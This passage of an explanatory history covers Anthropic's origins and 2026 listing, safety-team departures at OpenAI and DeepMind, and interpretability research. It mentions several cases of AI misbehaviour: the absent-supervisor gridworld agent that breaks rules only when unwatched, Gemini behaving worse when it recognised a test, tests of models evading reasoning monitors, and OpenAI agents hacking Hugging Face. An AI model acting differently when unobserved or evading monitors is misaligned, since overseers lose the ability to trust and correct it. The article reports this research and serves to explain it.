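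He was more pointed with the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024. He denied that the group had left because it disliked OpenAI's investment deal with Microsoft, or disliked selling AI at all, and noted that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He cared about whether he trusted the way the organisation was going about it. He thought that if he had his own idea of how to do it, he should leave and carry it out, because "it is incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision".

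In the recorded conversation, several founders said they had not particularly wanted to start a company and had done so out of a sense of duty. They may well have felt that way, but they were speaking four years later, as owners of one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI's December 2020 announcement was written at the time, but it was a public farewell and mentioned no dispute. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished the founders well and said he looked forward to working with them.

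Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with many current and former OpenAI employees, describes a much less friendly parting. Hao reports that Amodei was dismayed to learn how much access to OpenAI's technology Altman had promised Microsoft in return for its $1 billion investment in 2019. He feared these promises would make it hard to hold back a model that turned out to be unsafe. She also describes disagreements over how quickly OpenAI should sell access to GPT-3, which Amodei's side wanted to do more slowly.

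Hao's account and Amodei's can be reconciled, since someone can be willing to sell a model and still object to a contract that limits his power to withdraw it. Both accounts trace the split to a loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders. News reports from the time of the share listing summarize the split in a sentence. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) describes a breakaway group who feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing* cites disputes over both leadership and safety, which fits the fuller accounts better.

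Not everyone who worked on safety at OpenAI joined them. Schulman stayed, and Christiano's departure in the same weeks was a separate one.

### The case for building large models

In March 2023, Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which explained why it was building powerful AI despite worrying about it. Anthropic expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and thought nobody yet knew how to train a very powerful system to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It also doubted that researchers could work this out by thought alone, because science and engineering usually advance through constant contact with the thing under study.

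This much is the bet of 2016, and it would justify experiments on any modern system. Anthropic needed a further step to justify building models close to the frontier, meaning the most capable that exist. It gave four reasons:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods need a capable model to work at all. In debate, for instance, a model has to be able to construct an argument and find the flaw in someone else's.
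- Researchers need to know how a safety method changes as models grow, and they can find out only by testing it on a range of sizes that includes large ones.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing evidence of it, which is likely to come only from large models.

Anthropic acknowledged that this argument creates a dilemma. Safety research that requires frontier models may hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but a laboratory that holds back too much may end up studying systems that no longer resemble the ones that matter. Anthropic did not claim to have a general solution and expected to weigh the two risks case by case.

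The four reasons are not equally strong. The second and third are hard to dispute, because an experiment on a large model requires a large model. But they show that safety researchers need access to one, and researchers can sometimes get that from a company that lets outsiders test its model. The founders could answer this objection better in 2021 than they could now, because hardly any outsiders could then look inside a leading model, which interpretability requires, or change its training, which RLHF requires.

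The first reason is also a cause for concern. If the worst problems appear only near human ability, a safety team must keep working with frontier models until they become dangerous, and its earlier results may give little warning of what it will find. Anthropic responded by planning for several possibilities. In the optimistic case, methods like RLHF would be largely sufficient. In the pessimistic case, alignment would be practically impossible, and the company's job would be to demonstrate this and help stop others from going ahead. Anthropic did not know which case it faced and hoped to find out through its research.

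### The first assistants, and a model kept indoors

Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in its first funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A second round raised $580 million in April 2022. According to Mint, $500 million of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At the time, the company had about 40 people and no product.

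In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues tried the simplest method first. They gave a language model a long prompt of 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well, and let the model continue in the same manner. The prompt took up space that the user might need, so they also trained the model to give the same answers without it, a technique they called context distillation. Larger models lost little ability with either method.

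They then compared three ways for a model to learn from people: imitating good examples, learning to tell good from bad, and learning to rank several answers from better to worse. Ranking did much better than imitation when answers varied by degrees of quality, and its lead grew with the size of the model. When an answer could only be right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails, learning to tell good from bad did little better than imitation.

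Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Contractors talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, which gave the researchers examples of what to discourage. The researchers retrained their models about once a week on new conversations, returning to the continual feedback that Ziegler and colleagues had abandoned as too complicated.

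Keeping the helpfulness and harmlessness data apart exposed a conflict between the two goals. A model trained only to be helpful would also help with harmful requests, while one trained heavily to be harmless became evasive, because refusing is an easy way to avoid harm. OpenAI had mostly prioritized helpfulness when training InstructGPT, which it described in a paper the month before. The Anthropic team trained models on a mixture of both kinds of data and found that larger models handled the conflict better.

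The effect of RLHF on ability also depended on model size. Ouyang and colleagues had found that basic RLHF made their models worse at several standard tests. Bai and colleagues saw the same in their small models, but their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models generally improved. A laboratory with only small models would have concluded that safety training reduces ability. This is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that researchers have to test their methods at a range of sizes. It is weaker evidence that they need the largest model available, because GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters as Bai and colleagues' largest model.

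In spring 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its assistant, and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. Anthropic explained in *Core Views* that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, even when it published nothing about how they worked. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it said, the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. In 2024 Dario Amodei told *Time* that he suspected holding Claude back had been right, but that it was not clear-cut.

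The decision meant that Anthropic lost a chance to be first in a market that turned out to be enormous, so it is the strongest early sign that the founders meant what they said about restraint. But the company was also very small and had no experience of serving the public. It made a similar choice in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations doing cybersecurity work. By then it had a large business selling its other models.

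### The company in late 2026

Anthropic grew from about 40 people in April 2022 to roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The last two figures come from its S-1, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Revenue grew even faster, from $41 million in 2023 (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*) to $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026.

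The S-1 also shows a net loss of $80.74 billion for that half-year. About $72 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares and the shares had become more valuable. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites an amended filing of 2 November that shows revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the next quarter. By then Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

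Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and the shares closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares that staff and others have a right to receive later.

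The founders kept control of most decisions that go to shareholders because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes. However, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

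The prospectus is mixed evidence of how far the founding concerns have survived. The first of its 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways and may do so again. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought after a close reading that the document played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Some of the soothing tone is to be expected in a document written for investors. But the argument in 2023 was that safety research needed frontier models, and by 2026 Anthropic had a commercial reason to stay at the frontier whatever its safety researchers needed.

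Several teams at Anthropic now do safety research. Olah leads interpretability, as he did at OpenAI. Leike joined in May 2024 to start a team on scalable oversight and on using AI to automate alignment research. Earlier that year Evan Hubinger, who had come from MIRI, introduced a team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety methods. The Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham led in 2025, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In October 2024 Kaplan took over from McCandlish as the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to what its models can do.

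Four people from the original agendas have held leading posts at Anthropic. Dario Amodei runs the company, Brown obtains its computing power, and Olah and Leike came to run safety research. Schulman also joined, in August 2024, but left after about six months. Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, works there too.

The founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and the company repeated it in its S-1. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects, and he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

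The seven founders owned about 1.69 billion shares before the listing. Sataua valued the pledged portion at $79.4 billion, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. At the $83 offer price, it is worth about $112 billion. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. Their share sales are restricted for up to a year after the listing, although each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering.

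A founder could give away the full 80% promised and still help control the company, because each founder keeps a say over the special share as long as he or she holds at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she owned at the listing.

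## What became of the safety teams that stayed at OpenAI and DeepMind?

OpenAI's main alignment team, called Reflection, had seven members at the end of 2020. None of them went straight to the newly founded Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI in 2022. But the team had lost Christiano, its leader, and the Amodeis, who had helped oversee it. Leike now led the group, which OpenAI renamed the Alignment team.

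Leike had helped start DeepMind's safety group, so the two teams were similar. Both started with games and simple simulations before moving to language models, and both did safety research inside a company that was trying to build more capable AI as fast as it could. By late 2026 OpenAI had broken up or merged its safety teams several times, and most of the people who had led them had left. DeepMind's group still existed, though it had changed its name, its methods and many of its members, and some of its earliest members had stayed for years.

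### Superalignment and its 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Sutskever in charge of Superalignment, a project to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They planned to rely largely on AI systems to do the alignment research. The team's best-known experiments, on what it called weak-to-strong generalisation, used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

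OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over the four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would be 2% of the company's total if its computing power later grew tenfold. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would receive in the first or second year.

The project lasted ten months. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and soon took him back, and three directors concerned about AGI safety lost their seats. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded their team and said it was spreading the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".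 Altman and Brockman answered that safety work had to keep increasing with the stakes of each new model, and that they would accept delays if a model wasn't ready.

Leike's complaint is good evidence that the team had less computing power than it needed, but it doesn't show how far OpenAI fell short of the 20%, because he gave no figure.

### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024.

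The head count was Kokotajlo's own. He didn't list the people he counted or say how he chose them, and since he had left four months earlier, he presumably relied partly on friends who were still there. A drop from 30 to 16 means 14 departures, and Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on RLHF. Kokotajlo himself would be the eleventh. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it includes only people who worked on controlling future AGI, and the line between them and those who worked on the safety of current products was not sharp. Some of the Superalignment staff had also moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could continue similar projects.

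So the estimate is a credible rough measure of how many specialists had left, but a less useful measure of how much safety work OpenAI was doing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but did not give its own count.

Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left, but he thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He also said its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. He had made up his own mind because of the board crisis.

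### More teams, more exits

OpenAI had other safety teams besides Superalignment. In 2023 it set up Preparedness, led by MIT professor Aleksander Madry, to test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. In July 2024 it moved Madry to a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI said he would still do core safety work, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left that October, and the company reassigned his staff. Fortune (2024) counted him among several people who had run into trouble at OpenAI over research they wanted to publish.

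The next team was Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. Gizmodo somewhat tentatively described it as the successor to Superalignment, though the connection was loose at best because OpenAI had already moved Superalignment's researchers to various other groups. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He resigned in July.

Days later Johannes Heidecke left too. He had been head of safety systems since 2024, responsible for model alignment and tests of dangerous capabilities. His exit followed a reorganisation that Stan (2026) described in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, it was the second time in less than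 two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under someone who led research. Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, left that month, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

After a merger of this kind, safety researchers work closely with the people training a model and can influence its training much more easily than they could from a separate department. But the merger also makes one executive responsible both for deciding whether a model is safe enough and for how quickly research moves. The reorganisation alone doesn't show which effect was stronger at OpenAI.

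### Three dismissals

The most bitter dispute began with a question about how models think. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. People can read this writing, called the chain of thought, and sometimes learn why a model did what it did. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, neither of whom yet worked at OpenAI, led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this source of information. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta.

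By the summer of 2026 all three worked at OpenAI, and people at several AI companies were discussing designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it within OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

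On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story confused, and the company began looking for the source. This account of what followed comes mostly from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. About a week later, around the start of October, OpenAI fired all three.

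OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement printed in The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

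The researchers say they never received a written explanation. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says communicating with METR was his job. Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company did not object to the access itself, which makes the case against Wang especially unclear.

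In a post quoted by Associated Press (2026), Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The use of Signal isn't in dispute, and OpenAI had a reason to worry about private channels because it was guarding the design of its newest model. But OpenAI has not published what it found, and no public evidence settles why it fired them.

In an open letter, the three fired researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, keep its researchers talking openly with outside experts, and honour its promise to bring in independent assessors. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to cut off METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the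 company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other organisations would start work inside the company. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, and thezvi argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's terms fell short of that. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

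### Robinson's complaint, and who is in charge

David Robinson resigned in the same period for a different reason. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* dates his essay in *The Atlantic* to 3 October.

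Robinson objected to OpenAI's engineering habit of releasing models, waiting for problems and then fixing them. He thought this guaranteed failures once the models could act on their own. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake couldn't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

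Robinson's criticism carries some weight because he is not especially worried about human extinction, according to thezvi, who quotes his essay at length. Achiam also called him sober and said he had not approached the work from an ideology. Achiam agreed that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI, but thezvi thought that even the culture Robinson wanted would be inadequate for superintelligence. Robinson himself said that nobody knows how to align such systems, however much effort a company makes.

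In October 2026, Glaese was still vice-president of research and safety. Madry, who had left OpenAI in May to work on the economic uses of AI, returned that month. He said he came back because AI progress had since entered a different phase, in which safety had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that Pachocki had asked him to help with questions about the pace of progress and how it should affect the company's strategy.

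OpenAI continued to do a good deal of safety work after most of the early managers of its safety procedures had left. In September 2026 it rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first model to get that rating, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the safeguards. The company also paused some training during 2026 because of safety problems. Its researchers published tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and released them for others to use. In November the company introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and listed the announcement on its *Safety* page.

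### DeepMind's boards of squares

In 2017 DeepMind's group published *AI Safety Gridworlds*. It was written by Leike, Martic, Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. A gridworld is a small board on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The researchers designed boards for eight safety problems, including side effects and what happens when people try to interrupt an agent.

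Each board has two scores. The agent learns from the reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also calculate a performance score, which the agent never sees, to measure what they actually want. On the boards about badly specified goals, the two scores differ.

One of these boards is called the absent supervisor. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. A short route runs across a forbidden square, and a longer one goes round it. In half of the runs a supervisor is present, and crossing the square costs 30 points. In the other half the supervisor is away and crossing is free. The agent can tell which kind of run it is in. Suppose the short route takes 6 steps and the long one 10:

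| Route | Reward, supervisor present | Reward, supervisor absent | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 14 | 44 | 14 |
| Long | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The performance score always subtracts the 30 points, because the designers want the agent to stay off the square whether or not it is supervised. An agent that maximises its reward will go around the square when supervised and cross it when not. Better learning makes this worse, since a weaker agent might not learn to tell the two situations apart.

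The researchers tried two standard learning algorithms on the boards, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily, which was partly the purpose. Each board turned a vague worry into a scored test that anyone with a laptop could run.

### From toys to Gemini

DeepMind then moved to language models, as OpenAI had, with some of the same people, including Irving. In 2022 Glaese led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Raters judged which reply they preferred and whether Sparrow had broken specific rules. Glaese later moved to OpenAI and was running its safety teams in late 2026.

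In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. This put two of the three original groups into one organisation, though Amodei and Olah had long since left Brain. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). A year later, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it built its models.

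The group that works on AGI became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). In August 2024 it was led by Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe, Dave Orr and Anca Dragan, who also headed the wider safety and alignment organisation. Legg was its executive sponsor. The team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in size. One member said it could reasonably be counted as anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on who was included. In the same month, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's specialists had fallen from 30 to 16. Both counts are rough and may include different kinds of work, but they clearly moved in opposite directions.

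In 2025 the team set out its plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, three of the eight people behind the gridworlds, co-wrote it with Shah, Dragan and others. The paper concentrates on misuse of AI by people and on misalignment. It proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers should train a model to behave well, with AI helping people to judge its work, and they should restrict and monitor the model in case that training has failed. The team assumes, much as Christiano did in 2016, that AGI will come from roughly the present methods and that progress will be fairly continuous, so that researchers can find and fix problems along the way.

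Shah told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours much the same in December 2025. He expected to see problems coming and thought researchers could already work step by step on hard tasks such as overseeing systems more capable than people. He conceded some risk at the point where AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, because its good behaviour until then might not continue.

By July 2026 the team had moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain that it used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's family of language models, because such problems took a great deal of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. They now think present models are probably similar enough to the ones that could greatly speed up AI research for progress on aligning Gemini to have a good chance of carrying over. This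 work is more likely to carry over than the gridworld research was, since the lessons only have to apply to a language model's near successors, but it provides less evidence about a system far more capable than those models.

Much of the team's recent work concerns the chain of thought, the subject over which the three OpenAI researchers fell out with their employer. Several studies had found that models' written reasoning often did not match how they reached their answers, and many researchers had concluded that it was useless for safety. Shah and Farquhar's team thought this was mostly true of easy tasks, which models can do without writing out their reasoning. The team reasoned that on a hard task a model has to write down its intermediate steps to succeed, so the text must contain information about what it is doing. The team tested this and found that models struggled to evade monitors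 on such tasks. It also devised a measure, opaque serial depth, of how far the argument still applies to new model designs. Even where the argument holds, people may not be able to understand the information in the text. So far models tend to reason in ordinary language, a tendency that comes from pretraining.

When the team tested Gemini for misaligned behaviour, the model sometimes behaved worse if it recognised that it was being tested, the opposite of what one would expect from the absent supervisor gridworld. In this case, the model had treated the exercise as a test of strategic skill. The team now also builds tests from people's real use of its models, partly because these are harder for the models to recognise as tests.

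The team claims credit for much of this influence in a post that also points readers to job openings. Some of the claims are easy to check, such as that Google added a section on misalignment to its frontier safety framework, which Shah and Farquhar say was the first in any company's framework. Their belief that they changed the whole field's view of the chain of thought is harder to verify.

### DeepMind's own upheaval

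Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since its founding, gave up daily management in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Hassabis remained chair and told staff in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would keep working on AGI strategy and advise the new leaders.

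News emerged the same month that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. This was the opposite of the 2024 decision to bring such teams closer to the models. Some staff worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports concern about losing access. It is unclear whether the move affected ASAT, and the figure of 90 is not an estimate of ASAT's size.

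Two members of DeepMind's AGI safety team announced in September that they had left. Bilal Chughtai said he was extremely worried by where AI was heading and wanted to help more people work on reducing the danger. Josh Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and gone to METR. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind but thought nobody knew how to make self-improving AI reliably safe. Their public complaint was about the direction of the whole industry, which makes their exits different from Leike's.

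### Why did one team last?

Legg, a DeepMind founder, co-wrote the gridworlds paper in 2017, sponsored the safety team in 2024 and co-wrote its plan in 2025. His nearest equivalents at OpenAI, the cofounders Sutskever and Schulman, both left in 2024. Leike said publicly that he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and resources, and Kokotajlo dated his loss of hope to the board crisis. DeepMind had no public crisis of that kind. It seems likely that Legg's steady support protected DeepMind's team, but this is an inference from who stayed, and it can't be tested.

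Other explanations are more speculative. OpenAI made a large, public and measurable promise to Superalignment, which gave its researchers a specific reason to be disappointed. Its staff could also join former colleagues at Anthropic, as Leike and Schulman did. Beliefs may matter too, since someone who expects to see dangers in time, as Shah does, has less reason to resign than someone who thinks AGI is close and the company unprepared, as Kokotajlo did. If so, the difference is partly due to whom each company hired.

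The evidence is also lopsided, because much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's safety teams comes from people who left unhappy, while much of what they know about DeepMind's comes from the people who lead it. If DeepMind's former staff had talked as freely in 2024 as OpenAI's did, the contrast might look smaller. The growth figures and the names on the papers would still favour DeepMind, but they measure whether a team survived, not how often the company took its advice.

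## How did interpretability grow from a few people into several research groups?

Interpretability researchers study a network's calculations directly, so they don't have to rely on the model's written reasoning. These calculations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and for decades most people assumed nobody could make sense of them. According to Wiblin, only a handful of people worked on the problem around 2020, and hundreds did by 2025.

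### A subject missing from the list

Olah shared first authorship of *Concrete Problems* with Dario Amodei, but interpretability was not one of the paper's five problems. The subject came with Olah, who spent four years at Google Brain, moved to OpenAI in 2018 to lead its interpretability team, and then took the work to Anthropic. In *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, a job advertisement online in April 2024, Anthropic traced its team's work to papers that members had written before the company existed. Amodei has called Olah one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the "black box".

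So interpretability began as one researcher's programme, which three employers paid for in turn, but Olah's reasons for pursuing it were close to those behind the 2016 list. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said he had no confident view of what the safety problem was. He thought theorising about it in advance could easily lead people astray, and he wanted to find out by experiment how systems might be unsafe.

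He described several degrees of success. At best, researchers would understand a powerful system completely and know that it was not lying to them. If that proved too hard, they might understand one part well enough to tell whether the system was being manipulative at that moment. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time, and developers could then start again with a new system. Researchers still disagree about which to aim for.

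### Curves in image models

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number. Olah's early method, feature visualisation, shows what a neuron responds to. The software starts with an image of random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's output, and adjusts every pixel slightly to raise that output. After many repetitions, the noise turns into stripes, fur or whatever else the neuron responds to most strongly.

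These pictures don't explain how the neuron works, so Olah's team at OpenAI turned to circuits, small groups of neurons and the weights that connect them. *Zoom In*, their March 2020 article, describes circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Some of its neurons detect curves at a particular angle. An arc is roughly a chain of short lines, each turned slightly from the one before. The weights from earlier line detectors into a curve detector are positive where the line fits the arc at that point and negative where it runs the wrong way. Plotting those weights as an image shows the arc.

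The researchers tested this explanation by writing the weights by hand, and the result still detected curves. This is a much stricter test than judging whether an explanation is plausible. They also found the same circuits in networks with other designs and training data. If this holds generally, studying one network reduces the work of studying the next.

Some of what they found was more complicated. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, one neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana".

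The obvious objection was that the work might not scale to large models. Olah said in 2021 that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3 has 3.5 million times as many. He was still optimistic, because circuits contain repeated patterns that can simplify the work enormously, and because society might pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

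### How a language model repeats a name

At Anthropic, the team began studying transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer contains attention heads, which let it draw on earlier words while it processes the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) covered tiny models with at most two layers, made up only of attention heads. In the two-layer models, the researchers found a circuit they named the induction head.

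Suppose a story mentions Elsbeth Quill, and the name "Elsbeth" appears again a page later. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Quill" is marked "came after Elsbeth". When the model reaches the second "Elsbeth", a head in the second layer finds the word with that mark, "Quill", and makes it more likely as the next word. The circuit works even for names that never appeared in training, because it depends on where words appear, not which words they are.

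A second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), compared 34 models. Induction heads formed during a short stretch of training, when the models also suddenly got better at using earlier parts of a text. The researchers showed cause and effect in small models by interfering with the heads, but their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

### More features than neurons

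Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time reveals little about how a model works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), also from Anthropic, offered an explanation. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as whether a text is in Hebrew. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. The researchers called this superposition.

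In one small example, a network represented five features with two numbers by arranging them like the points of a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a false signal of cos 72°, about 0.31, appears along each neighbouring direction, and one of −0.81 along each of the other two. The network can remove all four false signals by setting negative values to zero and subtracting a small amount from positive ones. If two features are active together, the signals add up and cause errors, so superposition helps only when most features are usually off, which is true of most subjects a text might mention.

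To recover the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the first network's activity x, a list of numbers, and turns it into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero. Then it tries to rebuild x from f, giving an approximation x̂. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x, and the second grows with the total activity of the features. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a total activity of 2, and another has an error of 0.04 and a total activity of 6. With λ at 0.01, the losses are 0.12 and 0.10, so the more accurate solution has the lower loss. With λ at 0.05, they are 0.20 and 0.34, so the sparser solution does. The formula doesn't measure whether the features mean anything to a person or whether the original network uses them, so researchers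 have to check both afterwards.

In October 2023, Anthropic's team reported in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it had extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The layer had 512 neurons, and the main analysis used 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. A separate group outside the big companies had published similar results on small open models a few weeks earlier. By the following spring, Anthropic was telling job applicants that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge".

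In May 2024 the team extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. About two thirds of the 34 million never switched on in a large sample of text. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers held that feature at an artificially high level, Claude claimed to be the bridge. OpenAI followed in June with 16 million features from GPT-4.

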